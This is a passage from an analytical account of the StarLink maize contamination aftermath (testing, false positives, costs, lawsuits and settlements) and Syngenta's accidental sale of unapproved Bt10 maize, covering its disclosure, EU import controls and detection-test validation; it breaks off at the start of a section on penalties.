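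On 27 July EPA announced that a legal limit for StarLink in food was "not currently supported". Aventis had made a fairly strong case that the risk was small, but the law required a reasonable certainty of no harm. Mills that followed FDA's advice could continue to accept lots in which test strips detected no StarLink, but they gained no legal protection if a more sensitive test later found it in their products.

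In March 2001 EPA had also announced that it would no longer grant split approvals, which allowed a modified crop in feed but not in food. StarLink was the only crop that had ever received one. Developers would now need approval for food before farmers could grow a crop for feed.

### Positives without StarLink

By 2004 only about 4 strip tests in 10,000 were positive, and the results needed checking. That March, StarLink Logistics began asking sites to send the extracts that had tested positive to a USDA laboratory in Raleigh, North Carolina. The laboratory repeated the strip test on 56 of them, and only 14 were positive again.

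Petersen and Barraj expected false positives to become more common as StarLink disappeared. They noted that the water, the temperature, the age of the strip and careless technique could all affect a result. Even if such errors stay equally common, they make up a growing share of the positives. Suppose the strip always reacts when a sample contains StarLink and also reacts by mistake in 3 of every 10,000 clean samples. The results for 100,000 tests would be:

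| Samples that contain StarLink | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 27 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 30 | 23% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 30 | 97% |

The error rate used here comes from the programme's results. In 2004 the sites reported 341 positives in 871,410 tests, or 39 per 100,000, and the laboratory could not reproduce three-quarters of those it checked. The actual error rate cannot have stayed constant, because by 2006 all positives, true and false, had fallen to about 10 per 100,000.

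A sample could still contain the protein even if a repeat strip test did not confirm the first result. The Raleigh laboratory examined 23 of the unconfirmed extracts with a plate test. This test also uses antibodies, but it measures the amount of protein and can detect about 0.1 ppb. The laboratory found the protein in 17 of the extracts, at levels up to 18 ppb, just below what the strip could reliably detect.

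The plate test also had problems. In 2005 the Raleigh laboratory used it on 1,132 maize samples that USDA inspectors had collected nationwide. All had passed the strip test, but 129 of them (11.4 percent) tested positive on the plate, with an average reading of 0.26 ppb. A sample with one StarLink kernel in 800 would have given a reading about 70 times as high. A second USDA laboratory then retested all 129, along with some of the negatives, without knowing the earlier results. It found no Cry9C in any of them.

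Seed from before StarLink existed produced the same kind of result. A maize breeder had kept 31 breeding lines from the 1970s and early 1980s, and the Raleigh laboratory tested five kernels from each. Of the 155 kernels, 16 appeared to contain Cry9C. The laboratory had measured each kernel twice, and only one of the 16 was positive both times. Another gave 10.11 ppb in one measurement and 0.33 in the other. The second laboratory tested ten seeds from the lots that had given positives, and all ten were negative. It confirmed the reading on one extract that Raleigh had prepared.

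EPA was not certain what had caused the readings. The test materials might have been faulty or contaminated. The antibodies might have reacted to another protein, such as Cry1F, which was legal in maize by then. The old seed might also have carried natural Cry9C, since the bacterium that makes it can live on plants and in grain dust. The gene in StarLink came from a bacterium in grain dust in the Philippines.

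The second laboratory tested whether dust from StarLink kernels could explain the traces in commercial maize. It tumbled StarLink and ordinary kernels together overnight, removed the StarLink and tested the ordinary kernels. They tested positive when the mixture had been 10 percent StarLink but not when it had been 1 percent. By 2005 the supply contained far less than 1 percent StarLink, so dust was an unlikely explanation.

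EPA recommended retesting any positive result close to a method's limit. If regulators had instead enforced zero tolerance with a single plate test, about one in nine of the 2005 samples would have failed on a reading that another laboratory could not reproduce.

### The end of testing

From October 2005 to September 2006, 99.99 percent of tests were negative. By 2007 the programme's database held results from more than 4 million tests on over 4 billion bushels. The company responsible for StarLink ran the database, and sites reported voluntarily, but federal agencies considered the data reliable. Records kept by USDA and the millers' association followed the same trend, but most of those results were also in the company's database, so they provide only limited independent confirmation.

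The random survey of 2005 was a better check, but it was small. If strip tests would still have been positive for 0.1 percent of the country's maize lots, a sample of 1,132 lots would have had about a one-in-three chance of missing them all.

EPA (2007), a draft white paper published that October, proposed ending routine testing. Eight trade groups supported the proposal. One of them, the North American Export Grain Association, wrote that the industry had found no Cry9C since October 2004. That date matches the last positive in the millers' 2004 records, but the programme's database points to around 80 positives between October 2005 and September 2006. Some or all of those may have been false positives.

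Two anonymous commenters objected. One complained that nobody had examined mill workers who had breathed in maize dust. EPA answered that dust controls and the diversion of positive lots had kept their exposure low, and that no reports had reliably linked an allergic reaction to Cry9C. As the agency acknowledged, such reports are a weak safeguard because they are most likely to reveal a strong allergen that affects many people.

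The main argument for stopping the testing was that people were eating very little Cry9C. Estimated intake at the 99.9th percentile of consumers had fallen about 8,000-fold, from 57 micrograms a day in 2000 to 0.007 in 2006. EPA attributed most of this drop to the clean-up, but part of it reflects a better method. The 2000 figure was a deliberately high estimate that the agency's own advisers had called too high, while the 2006 figure came from a simulation based on actual test results. Ordinary consumption of the old crops accounts for another part, and nobody measured how much the testing contributed in the early years.

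The 2006 estimate was probably still too high. Its model of the maize supply, carried over from the 2005 study, included the 11.4 percent of samples with faint plate readings, which the second laboratory failed to reproduce. These samples account for about four-fifths of all the Cry9C in the 2005 model, calculated by multiplying each group's share of the supply by its average reading.

No safe dose was known, so Petersen and Barraj made their comparison with an exposure that EPA had already accepted. In 2001 the agency had estimated that starch from wet mills might give some consumers up to 0.019 micrograms a day, and had judged a health concern unlikely. The 2005 estimate for all maize foods was 0.003 micrograms a day at the same percentile. Accepting the remaining traces was therefore consistent with EPA's earlier decision, but the comparison did not establish a safe dose, which the advisers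 had said nobody could identify.

EPA also asked what would happen if mills stopped testing. The company's consultants estimated that exposure at the 99.9th percentile would rise by less than 0.0002 micrograms a day, because so few lots were still failing. EPA announced the final white paper on 25 April 2008 (EPA 2008), and FDA withdrew its testing advice the same day.

In 2013, StarLink was reported in food on sale in Saudi Arabia. This is hard to reconcile with the American figures. If 13.4 percent of the untraced grain had remained from one year to the next, the whole American supply would have contained about three StarLink kernels by then. But the calculation leaves out stray seed and plants that grew without being sown, and EPA's advisers had expected traces of StarLink DNA to outlast the protein. StarLink could therefore have survived somewhere, but after the false alarms in Raleigh,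 confirming this would require an event-specific DNA test, repeated by a second laboratory.

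## What StarLink cost and who paid

StarLink lowered the price of American maize, reduced exporters' sales in Japan and South Korea, forced elevators and mills to test and reroute grain, and damaged food brands. These losses overlap. When a Japanese buyer switches to Brazilian maize, the American maize still sells, but at a lower price. Adding the full value of the lost sale to the fall in price would count some of the loss twice.

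### The price of maize

To measure the price fall, economists have to estimate what maize would have cost without StarLink. *Estimating the Market Effect of a Food Scare* (Carter and Smith, 2006) compares maize with sorghum, which can replace it in animal feed and had no genetically modified varieties. The two prices rise and fall together, and the gap between them had been stable for decades. At ports on the Gulf of Mexico, maize cost on average about 6 percent more than sorghum in both the 1980s and the 1990s, but about 2 percent less from January 2000 to September 2002.

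Carter and Smith searched daily prices from 1989 to 2002 for the day that best marked a shift in the average gap between maize and sorghum prices. The best fit was a break on 17 July 2000. Within two weeks maize had lost about 15 percent of its value relative to sorghum, partly because sorghum rose. To separate the two movements, they forecast both prices from the last trading day before the break and compared the forecasts with actual prices over the next six weeks. They estimated that maize was 6.8 percent cheaper than it would otherwise have been, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.2 to 9.4 percent. Maize began to recover relative to sorghum in December 2001, about 17 months after the break, but its relative price was still well below its old level the following summer.

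Maize was selling for $1.54 a bushel in central Illinois just before the price fell, and 6.8 percent of that is about 10 cents. On an annual crop of 9.5 billion bushels, that is about $1 billion.

The break came two months before the *Washington Post* reported StarLink in taco shells, which makes it harder to attribute to StarLink. The article itself barely moved the market. Maize dipped to $1.51 the next day and was back up to $1.60 by the end of the week. Carter and Smith think traders already knew about the contamination. Japan had begun testing in April 2000, and 20 of the 30 feed shipments it tested by September contained StarLink. Aventis had also sent the results of its grower survey to the EPA in January. In July, weekly maize sales to Japan fell to about a third of their usual level.

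This explanation is plausible, but the price data show only when prices changed, not why. Sorghum moved sharply first, rising from $1.78 to $1.90 at the Gulf on 18 July, and Illinois maize did not drop until several days later. Carter and Smith name no StarLink news from that week that would explain sorghum's rise, so something else may have caused part of the 6.8 percent.

Lin, Price and Allen, economists at USDA, compared the prices of StarLink maize and maize free of it. According to their figures, as cited by Carter and Smith, StarLink maize usually sold for about 5 percent less, and for as much as 10 percent less in the first weeks. This discount does not measure the general fall in maize prices, because if StarLink lowered the price of all American maize by the same amount, the discount would not change.

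In *Two Approaches to Measuring the Economic Impact of StarLink Corn*, Schmitz, Schmitz and Moss (2004) built their comparison price from a model of supply and demand. They started with average conditions from September 1997 to August 2000, when farmers received $2.06 a bushel. They assumed that keeping StarLink out added 19.75 cents a bushel to the cost of handling food maize and all maize bound for Japan. In their main case, the price fell by 10.18 cents a bushel and farmers lost $964 million. The loss was $589 million when they assumed that buyers responded more strongly to price.

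Schmitz and colleagues' main estimate is close to Carter and Smith's, but the agreement seems partly accidental. They express 19.75 cents as 9.6 percent of the market price, then lower the top of the demand curve (the price at which nobody would buy any maize) by 9.6 percent. In their main case the top of the American curve is three times the market price, so the model in effect adds 59 cents a bushel to American food maize instead of 19.75. With 19.75 cents throughout, the same model gives a price fall of about 5.4 cents and a loss of about $510 million.

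Their second model starts from exports. Japan bought 623 million bushels of American maize in the year to August 2000 and 573 million the year after, a fall of 8 percent, all of which they attribute to StarLink. The model has a similar flaw, because it treats an 8 percent fall in the quantity Japan bought as an 8 percent fall in the top of Japan's demand curve. Removing 50 million bushels of demand instead would have lowered the price by 1.7 cents at most.

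| Estimate | Published price fall per bushel | Published loss to farmers | Loss when recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and Smith, from sorghum prices | 6.8%, or about 10 cents | none given | about $1 billion |
| Schmitz and colleagues, from handling costs (main case) | 10.18 cents | $964 million | about $510 million |
| Schmitz and colleagues, from Japanese demand | 4.17 to 5.18 cents | $395 to $491 million | at most $165 million |

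Carter and Smith's estimate is the best guide to how far the price fell, because it uses actual prices rather than assumed costs. The models are more useful for working out who bore the loss.

American farmers had some protection from low prices. When the market price fell below a level called the loan rate, the federal government paid them the difference. In the second half of October 2000, this payment averaged 17 cents a bushel. If StarLink lowered the price by 10.18 cents, the government covered the whole loss in those weeks. In late January the payment was only 6 cents, so farmers would have borne the other 4.18 cents.

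After allowing for these payments, Schmitz and colleagues cut the estimated loss from $964 million to $288 million. In their second model, a price fall of 5.18 cents cost farmers only $78 million. By that measure, the recalculated fall of 5.4 cents would have cost them between $80 million and $100 million, and taxpayers would have covered most of the rest. Livestock farmers gained from cheaper feed.

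### Lost exports

Staff at the US embassy in Tokyo blamed StarLink for an 8 percent fall (1.3 million tonnes) in Japan's imports of American maize in 2001. That maize was worth about $105 million at $2.06 a bushel, but other buyers took much of it, so the actual loss was smaller.

The lost sales were mainly of maize for food and starch. From November 2000 to June 2001, Japan's purchases of American maize for starch were 35 percent lower than a year earlier, and South Korea's purchases for food manufacturing were 34 percent lower. But by August 2001, South Korea's orders for all uses combined were ahead of the previous year's.

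Buyers also had reasons other than StarLink to go elsewhere. Argentina had its second large crop in a row, Brazil had a record one, and China was subsidizing its exports. The 8 percent fall is therefore better read as an upper estimate of how much StarLink reduced exports to Japan.

### Testing and diversion

The USDA estimated the cost of keeping non-modified maize separate, from country elevator to export port, at 22 cents a bushel, including 4 cents for testing. It based the estimate on high-oil maize, whose buyers accept about 5 percent of other maize, and Schmitz and colleagues thought StarLink's near-zero limits would cost more to meet. Buyers usually paid only 7 to 12 cents extra for grain free of StarLink, so someone else had to cover the difference.

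Aventis paid much of the cost of StarLink. The premium of 25 cents a bushel on the 2000 StarLink harvest would have cost about $13 million for 53 million bushels. Grain elevators were a bigger expense. By March 2001 they held more than 430 million bushels of mixed grain, mostly from the 1999 crop, which had lost between $30 million and $52 million in value at a discount of 7 to 12 cents a bushel. The company also covered elevators' extra costs for transport, storage and cleaning. In Iowa, which had more StarLink than any other state, Aventis had paid farmers and elevators about $10.5 million by October 2001.

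Nobody has published a reliable total for the buy-back. In the autumn of 2000, Aventis expected the buy-back to cost between $100 million and $1 billion. The partial figures suggest a cost near the lower end of that range, but they leave out most transport and testing and anything Aventis paid food companies.

For a time it was unclear whether Aventis would keep paying. In November 2000 the company said it planned to sell its crop business by the end of 2001. IATP, an advocacy group, belonged to the coalition that had commissioned the taco shell test. Its *StarLink's Impacts on the Farm Economy* warned that the sale could leave taxpayers, grain elevators and farmers with the bill. When Bayer agreed to buy the business in October 2001, Aventis kept the liability for StarLink.

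### Damage to brands

Taco Bell's restaurants had not sold the recalled shells, but they lost customers because the shells carried the Taco Bell name. In June 2001 Tricon Global Restaurants, which owned the chain, announced that suppliers of the supermarket shells would pay $60 million. All of the money went to the franchisees who ran most of the restaurants. The deal kept the suppliers' identities secret.

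In September 2001, franchisees and some shell suppliers sued Aventis, the seed company Garst, and the maize processors Gruma and Azteca Milling to recover money, but they dropped the case in December.

Investors seem to have expected little lasting damage to the wider industry. Carter and Smith cite an unpublished study of 17 agribusiness companies with links to maize. Only one had a significant fall in its share price around the time of the *Post* article, and it had just issued a profit warning for unrelated reasons.

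### Which farmers could sue

Suppose a farmer who never planted StarLink harvests 50,000 bushels of maize and sells it for 10 cents a bushel less because of StarLink. He has lost $5,000, but American law makes it hard for him to recover the money because his crop is uncontaminated and he has never done business with Aventis.

The obstacle is the economic loss rule, which bars negligence claims for financial loss when no person or property was harmed. Courts first applied it to defective products. If a delivery truck breaks down and its owner loses business, he is supposed to rely on his contract with the seller, in which he could have negotiated a guarantee. Courts later extended the rule to people who had no contract with each other. When a bridge closes and shops on the far side lose customers, the shops usually cannot sue whoever damaged the bridge, partly because almost anyone who used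 the road could claim a loss.

Farmers who had not grown StarLink brought 15 lawsuits against Aventis and Garst, and the federal courts combined the cases in Chicago. The companies asked the judge to dismiss them. In July 2002, the judge let the main claims continue, but only for farmers whose own maize StarLink had contaminated (Moran 2002, *In Re StarLink Corn Products Liability Litigation*). At that stage he had to assume that the farmers' allegations were true, so he did not decide whether the companies were liable.

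For the farmer with 50,000 bushels, the result depends on where the StarLink got in:

- If his seed already contained it, the rule bars his claim, because he could have asked the seed seller for a guarantee.
- If pollen from a neighbour's field reached 5,000 bushels of his crop, he can sue, because StarLink has damaged his property.
- If a storage or transport company mixed StarLink with his maize while he still owned it, he can also sue.
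- If the mixing happened after he had sold the maize, or StarLink never touched it, he cannot recover the $5,000, nor the cost of any tests that buyers required.

Moran gave several reasons for treating farmers with contaminated maize differently from the shops beyond the bridge. The maize had suffered physical harm, since nobody could separate out the StarLink and the whole batch was unfit for food. The farmers had also had no chance to negotiate protection with anyone, and only a limited group of people could make the same claim. Moran did not decide how much of a farmer's wider loss could be added once the farmer had proved some contamination. It was therefore unclear whether the farmer with 5,000 contaminated bushels could also claim for the price fall on his other 45,000.

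Proving contamination would have been hard. A farmer who had sold his grain before the discovery had probably kept no sample, and his maize was now mixed with everyone else's.

Aventis also argued that federal pesticide law blocked the claims. That law forbids states from requiring more of a pesticide label than EPA does, and a court award can count as such a requirement. Moran therefore threw out arguments that the 660-foot buffer was too narrow or that StarLink should have contained a safer protein. But farmers could still argue that Aventis had broken EPA's conditions. They alleged that before the 2000 season Aventis had told seed representatives they didn't need to advise growers to keep StarLink separate, because the company expected EPA to approve the maize for food. They could also argue that Aventis had failed to pass EPA's warnings on to elevators and hauliers, who never saw the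 seed bag.

Judge Moran let the negligence claim proceed. Aventis had described a chain of six steps from EPA's approval to the fall in maize prices, and argued that the price fall was too remote from anything the company had done. Moran replied that the alleged duty was to keep StarLink out of other people's maize, and that the price fall was only a way of measuring the damage.

The claim for private nuisance, which means interfering with someone's use of their land, also survived. Moran accepted that drifting pollen could be a nuisance, but Aventis argued that it had lost control of the seed once growers bought it. He compared the case with one in Iowa, where a court let a shop sue the manufacturer of a neighbour's computer whose radiation was allegedly disrupting the shop's appliances. The manufacturer still serviced the computer and might have been able to fix the problem. Aventis arguably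 had even more control, since EPA had made it responsible for enforcing the growers' agreements. The licence conditions had failed to contain StarLink, but they gave farmers a way to sue over it. A claim for public nuisance, which concerns harm to a right shared by the public, also went ahead.

The claim for conversion failed. Conversion means deliberately taking or interfering with someone's goods so seriously that the wrongdoer should have to pay their full value. The farmers had not lost their maize, and most had sold it. They also did not allege that Aventis had contaminated it on purpose.

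Lawyers later relied on the decision in other crop cases. farmdoc daily (2015), a University of Illinois publication, lists it among the rulings that established that farmers could sue for negligence and nuisance over contaminated food supplies.

### The settlements

| Date | Who paid | Who received | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2001 | Undisclosed suppliers of supermarket taco shells | Taco Bell franchisees | $60 million |
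| March 2002 | Aventis, Garst, Kraft, Azteca Foods, Azteca Milling and Mission Foods | Consumers who complained of allergic reactions | $9 million |
| February 2003 | Aventis and Garst's parent group, Advanta | Farmers who had not grown StarLink | $110 million, or $100 million in some accounts |

The consumers' settlement came nine months after CDC reported finding no evidence that StarLink caused their symptoms. A federal judge approved it, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Judge approves $9 million settlement in bioengineered-corn suit [USA]*. The companies reportedly denied liability, so the payment is not evidence that StarLink made anyone ill.

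The two figures for the farmers' settlement are probably compatible. Schmitz and colleagues give a total of $110 million, including $10 million for property damage, which would leave $100 million for the fall in the general price of maize. But they cite a 2002 article for the total, and the settlement was not reached until February 2003, so the breakdown is less certain.

If it is right, about nine-tenths of the money was for the kind of loss that Moran had said farmers could recover only if their own crop was contaminated. Aventis may have preferred to pay rather than risk a trial over how much farmers with contaminated crops could claim. Because Aventis settled, no jury decided whether it had been negligent.

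Spread over the whole national crop, $100 million is about 1 cent a bushel. The farmer with 50,000 bushels would have received about $500 towards a loss of $5,000, or $300 if he paid his share of the estimated $44 million in legal fees. Federal payments might already have covered much of that loss.

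## How Bt10 maize was sold by mistake, 2001–2007

While American mills were still testing for StarLink, the Swiss company Syngenta was selling another maize that no authority had approved. Syngenta thought the seed was Bt11, an insect-resistant maize that was legal in the United States and that Europe had cleared for import, but some of it was Bt10, an unapproved sister event. The two make the same proteins, so the kind of quick test that mills used for StarLink could not tell them apart.

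### Two sister events

Bt10 and Bt11 both came from Northrup King, a seed company that later became part of Syngenta. In the early 1990s, the company created several events by inserting the same genetic material into maize several times. This history comes from EPA's *Consent Agreement*, the 2006 settlement of the agency's case against Syngenta. EPA registered Bt11 for field maize in 1996 and for sweetcorn in 1998, but did not register Bt10. Plants of both events make Cry1Ab, a Bt protein that kills corn borers, and PAT, which protects the plants from the weedkiller glufosinate.

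Bt10 got into breeding lines that Syngenta's staff believed to be Bt11. The company eventually found it in five lines, not all of which had gone into commercial seed. GAO blamed misidentified seed, but neither EPA's settlement nor USDA's *Noncompliance History* explains who confused the lines, or when. One wrong label on a packet of breeding seed could have caused the mix-up. After that, a protein test would have given breeders the result they expected, and farmers had no reason to complain because the maize resisted the same insects as Bt11.

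### How the error came out

Nature's *US launches probe into sales of unapproved transgenic corn* made the mistake public on 22 March 2005. It reported that a seed manufacturer had told Syngenta that the seed was not Bt11. According to FoodIngredientsFirst's *Syngenta announces settlement with USDA on unintended Bt10 corn* (2005), Syngenta said DNA-based testing had revealed the mistake. Both accounts can be true if the manufacturer ran the DNA test or prompted Syngenta to run one.

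Syngenta attributed the late discovery to advances in seed-testing technology. A *Nature* editorial, reposted in GMWatch's *Don't rely on Uncle Sam says Nature* (2005), replied that this would surprise anyone who thought the industry had always known which genes it was planting. The criticism was reasonable, since a private laboratory had found StarLink's DNA in taco shells in 2000. But a test that distinguishes Bt10 from Bt11 is useful only to someone who suspects that Bt10 might be present.

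Syngenta told EPA in a letter on 15 December 2004 that it might have distributed an unregistered event, which it had not yet identified. It sent updates in January as it found more affected lines, and by 10 March 2005 EPA had the company's records of sales, imports and exports. The agencies therefore knew a good deal before anyone told the public or foreign governments. EPA gave *Nature* a statement on 14 March. On 22 March, the day *Nature*'s article appeared and 97 days after Syngenta's first letter, US authorities informed the European Commission. They said maize products containing Bt10 had probably been reaching Europe since 2001 and probably still were.

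Syngenta and USDA said they had kept quiet because of the investigation (Elias 2005, *Tons of experimental biotech corn inadvertently sent to farmers*). Syngenta also told the journalist Leahy that informing the public was not its job while regulators were investigating. But Nature reported that officials and the company had spent months discussing how and when to release the news. White House staff had joined the discussions, partly because the United States was fighting the European Union over EU rules for tracing modified crops. The timing suggests that the Nature article, rather than progress in the investigation, prompted the notice to Brussels.

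### The ampicillin gene

In the first week, Syngenta's officials argued that Bt10 was basically identical to Bt11. When Syngenta and EPA admitted the release, neither mentioned that Bt10 also carried a gene for resistance to ampicillin, a common antibiotic. A Syngenta spokeswoman, Sarah Hull, confirmed this on 29 March. GMWatch's *Syngenta admits antibiotic-resistance genes in its rogue seeds* (2005), another repost from *Nature*, quotes Greg Jaffe of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, who called the earlier silence "quite scandalous".

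Genetic engineers multiply DNA in bacteria before putting it into plants. They attach an antibiotic resistance gene so that the antibiotic kills only the bacteria that failed to take up the DNA. The gene has no use in the finished plant, but critics worry that gut bacteria could acquire it from food and become resistant. Syngenta described the gene as inactive, which may well be true in maize, but the critics are concerned about what it would do in bacteria.

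The omission continued after the first announcement. In May 2005 a campaigner asked Jack Heinemann, a geneticist in New Zealand, to look at two Syngenta reports on Bt10. In *Critique of Syngenta's documents*, Heinemann (2005) wrote that he could find no mention of the resistance gene in either report.

### How much Bt10 there was

Farmers could have planted about 37,000 acres (15,000 hectares) with Bt10 between 2001 and 2004, according to swissinfo. They planted nearly ten times as much StarLink in 2000 alone. American farmers plant roughly 80 million acres of maize a year, so Bt10 would have taken up about 0.012 percent of the maize land over the four seasons.

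*Brussels clears lab detection test for Bt 10* (Partos, 2005) gives the amount of grain as about 133 million kilograms. That is 8.9 tonnes a hectare, an ordinary American yield, so the estimate is probably just the acreage multiplied by the average yield. The Commission thought about 1,000 tonnes of food and feed containing Bt10 had entered Europe. If that means 1,000 tonnes of Bt10 itself, and it was mixed in at the national average of 0.012 percent, it was spread through more than 8 million tonnes of imports.

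The starting date is less certain than most accounts imply. In its first letter, Syngenta mentioned plantings in 2002, 2003 and 2004, and EPA counted sales from February 2002 to June 2004. Seed sold in February 2002 yields grain that autumn, so Bt10 could have reached Europe in 2001 only if Syngenta had distributed some earlier. Syngenta later gave 2001 as the first year, and EPA noted that later submissions might have revised the early records.

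The Register (2005) reported that Syngenta would not say whether Bt10 had reached Europe or which countries had received the seed. EPA later announced that the company had disclosed possible distribution in the United States, Europe and South America. Besides the seed, grain grown in the United States also went abroad. Greenpeace's *GM Contamination Register Report 2005* (2005) lists Japan among the places affected as well.

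### Europe requires certificates

In its *Commission Decision of 18 April 2005 on emergency measures* (Decision 2005/317/EC), the European Commission complained that neither Syngenta, which had reported the contamination in December, nor the US authorities had supplied the data for a safety assessment. The US authorities also could not guarantee that exports were free of Bt10, because American handlers did not separate or trace these products.

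The decision covered two animal feeds from the United States, maize gluten feed (a by-product of extracting starch by wet milling) and brewers' grains. According to the US authorities, these were the only products of modified American maize that Europe imported. Each consignment needed a report from an accredited laboratory showing that it contained no Bt10. If a consignment arrived without one, the importer had to pay for a test and keep the feed off the market until the result came. Member states also had to randomly sample feed already on sale.

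The report had to be based on a validated test specific to Bt10, but no European laboratory had validated one by the day the Commission adopted the decision.

### A test for one event

A test for Bt10 has to target the junction between the inserted DNA and the native maize DNA. Testing for the Cry1Ab gene would not be enough, because Bt11 and several other modified maizes also carry a version of it.

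To find that junction, someone with Bt10 plants reads the DNA outwards from the insert until the sequence is ordinary maize. The test designer then chooses two primers, short pieces of DNA that each attach to a matching sequence, one on the maize side of the junction and the other in the insert. PCR copies the DNA between them. Another event may contain both sequences, but they lie too far apart in the genome for PCR to copy the DNA between them.

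In the final version of the Bt10 test, the primers are 29 and 28 bases long and mark off a stretch of 117 base pairs. The second primer exactly matches the beginning of the widely used ampicillin-resistance gene. The test therefore relies on a gene that Syngenta had left out of its first public account. An outside laboratory that believed the two events differed only in location would have had no reason to look for it.

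A laboratory also needs genuine Bt10 DNA, because without it a negative result could simply mean that the test doesn't work. Syngenta supplied DNA from Bt10 and from a nearly identical unmodified line, according to the *Report on the in-house validation of a detection method for event Bt10* (2005) from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. GeneScan, a testing company, provided the method, and the Centre then checked it.

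A company applying to sell a modified crop in Europe has to provide a detection method and samples. EURL GMFF's *Validation Report* (2016), from the EU's reference laboratory for modified food, describes how Genective did this for one of its maizes. In the United States, EPA responded to StarLink by requiring developers of pesticidal crops to provide a quick detection method as part of registration. Neither rule helps with an event that nobody has tried to register. GAO found that when USDA suspected an escape, it depended on developers to hand over tests and samples voluntarily. Developers had cooperated up to then, but no regulation required them to.

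### How the laboratory checked it

The Joint Research Centre first tested the method on 21 and 22 April 2005 and cleared it for use. It could detect Bt10 at levels below 0.1 percent, but it also produced stray bands from other maize, which made results harder to read. GeneScan sent a version with new primers in June. Mazzara, Foti and colleagues (2005) describe their early July checks of this version in *Report on the In-House Validation of an event-specific Detection Method*.

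They first tested DNA that should give no result: eleven other modified maizes, including Bt11 and StarLink, eight unmodified maize lines, a modified sugar beet and a modified soybean. Only Bt10 produced the 117-base-pair band. One of the maizes, Bt176, also carries an ampicillin-resistance gene, so its negative result was good evidence that the test was not just detecting that gene.

Next they diluted Bt10 DNA to find the smallest amount the test could detect in at least 95 percent of tubes.

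| Copies of Bt10 DNA in each tube | Tubes tested | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 21 | 21 |
| 20 | 21 | 21 |
| 4 | 21 | 20 |
| 0 | 21 | 0 |

At four copies, the test succeeded in 20 of 21 tubes, or 95.2 percent, which was enough to pass, but one more failure would have made it fall short. With so few tubes, the true success rate could be as low as about 76 percent. Each tube held 50 nanograms of maize DNA, or about 18,400 copies of the genome, so four copies made up 0.022 percent.

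A third check most closely resembled the original mistake. Mazzara and colleagues mixed Bt10 DNA into Bt11 DNA. The test detected Bt10 in all 21 tubes at 1 percent and all 21 at 0.1 percent, and found none in pure Bt11. They also gave laboratories a way to confirm a positive result, using an enzyme that cuts the Bt10 product into pieces of 40 and 77 base pairs. A product of the right length that did not split this way would not be Bt10.

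### The argument over the controls

The US government opposed trade measures from the start. A week before the Commission acted, Agriculture Secretary Mike Johanns said that Bt10 posed no threat to people, plants or animals and that sanctions would not be justified, according to Reuters' *EU should not punish US in biotech corn case* (2005). EPA and USDA had concluded that Bt10 raised no health or environmental concern, partly because there was so little of it and partly because it was so similar to Bt11.

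Syngenta made the same safety argument but avoided a dispute. In its statement on the USDA settlement, carried by SeedQuest, the company maintained that the gene's different location did not affect safety, and promised to give the Commission any further information it needed.

Campaign groups wanted more than certificates. Friends of the Earth Europe's *GMO Corn Scandal* (2005) accused Syngenta of misleading governments and demanded that the Commission remove the maize from the food chain. *Public In the Dark as Illegal GE Corn Enters Food Supply*, by the American pesticide campaign group PANNA, objected mainly to the secrecy, since the agencies had consulted the White House while the public knew nothing.

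The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) took a position between these. It could not carry out a full risk assessment because Syngenta had apparently never meant to sell Bt10 and had no adequate set of safety studies. EFSA still thought harm was unlikely, since the new proteins were the same as in Bt11 and exposure was very low, but it relied on information from Syngenta that it could not independently verify.

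The mix-up had also cast doubt on the safety studies of Bt11. EFSA was assessing Bt11 for cultivation in Europe at the time and needed an assurance that the maize in those studies had been Bt11. Syngenta gave that assurance, and EFSA adopted a final opinion on 20 April.

On toxicity alone, Johanns had the better argument, but it assumed that Syngenta had described Bt10 correctly, and the company had already left a gene out of its description. European law also treats an unapproved event as a risk until someone shows otherwise. The Commission had asked for an American guarantee without getting one, and it limited the certificates to the two products likely to be affected. That seems proportionate for the spring of 2005. The length of time the controls stayed in force is harder to defend.

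### What a negative result was worth

The controls caught one contaminated shipment, which had left the United States before its test results were ready. The importer reported the contamination on 24 May 2005, before the ship reached Ireland. National inspectors found no other case.

The Commission reviewed the measure in October 2005 and March 2006 and kept it both times. By the second review, Syngenta's tests in the United States had found no Bt10 for about four months. The Commission would not rely on those results until the Joint Research Centre had re-examined the method, in case the test was missing Bt10.

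A test can miss a trace of Bt10 by chance. If a share *p* of the maize genomes in a sample is Bt10, a tube with 18,400 genomes contains 18,400*p* copies of Bt10 on average. The copies fall into tubes at random, so the chance that a tube contains none is e^(−18,400*p*).

| Bt10 share of genomes | Average copies in a tube | Chance that a tube contains none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18 | almost zero |
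| 0.022% | 4 | 2% |
| 0.012% | 2.2 | 11% |
| 0.005% | 0.9 | 40% |
| 0.001% | 0.2 | 83% |

The real chance of a miss is somewhat higher, because the reaction sometimes fails to copy a lone molecule. It is higher still if the grain came from hybrid seed with only one Bt10 parent line, because about half the genomes in the harvested grain would contain Bt10. Feed with 0.012 percent Bt10 grain would then have Bt10 in 0.006 percent of its genomes, and a third of the tubes would contain no copies. Laboratories can reduce the risk by running several tubes, but a certificate of absence still meant only that any Bt10 was below a few hundredths of a percent.

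A systematic error would be worse, because repeating the test would not reveal it. The Joint Research Centre had validated the method on one sample of Bt10 DNA, but Syngenta had found Bt10 in five breeding lines. If the junction had changed in one of those lines during breeding, the primers might not attach, and then every laboratory using the test would miss that line. This was unlikely, because junctions normally pass unchanged from one generation to the next, but tests on the original sample could not rule it out.

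A separate team developed its own Bt10 test and compared it with Syngenta's. *Development and Evaluation of Event-Specific Qualitative PCR Methods* reports that both tests were specific to Bt10 and could detect it at less than about 0.05 percent. This makes a basic flaw in Syngenta's test less likely, but it would not rule out a variant junction unless the team had also tested DNA from all five lines.

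Inf'OGM (2007) reported that the Joint Research Centre had confirmed the method was appropriate and that member states voted on 16 January 2007 to lift the controls. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 7 March 2007 repealing Decision 2005/317/EC* (2007) formally lifted them on the grounds that tests in the United States had found no Bt10 since early November 2005 and that Syngenta had taken steps, with USDA involved, to keep Bt10 out of its breeding stock and commercial seed. Member states had to continue random testing for six more months.

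Syngenta supplied the American test results, and USDA verified the testing method. European inspectors' negative results came from a different source, but any systematic error in the test would affect them too. The timing of the last positives is further evidence. They stopped as the 2005 harvest was replacing the 2004 crop, the last one farmers had planted before Syngenta discovered its mistake. Removing the seed and using up the old grain would produce that pattern.

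### The penalties

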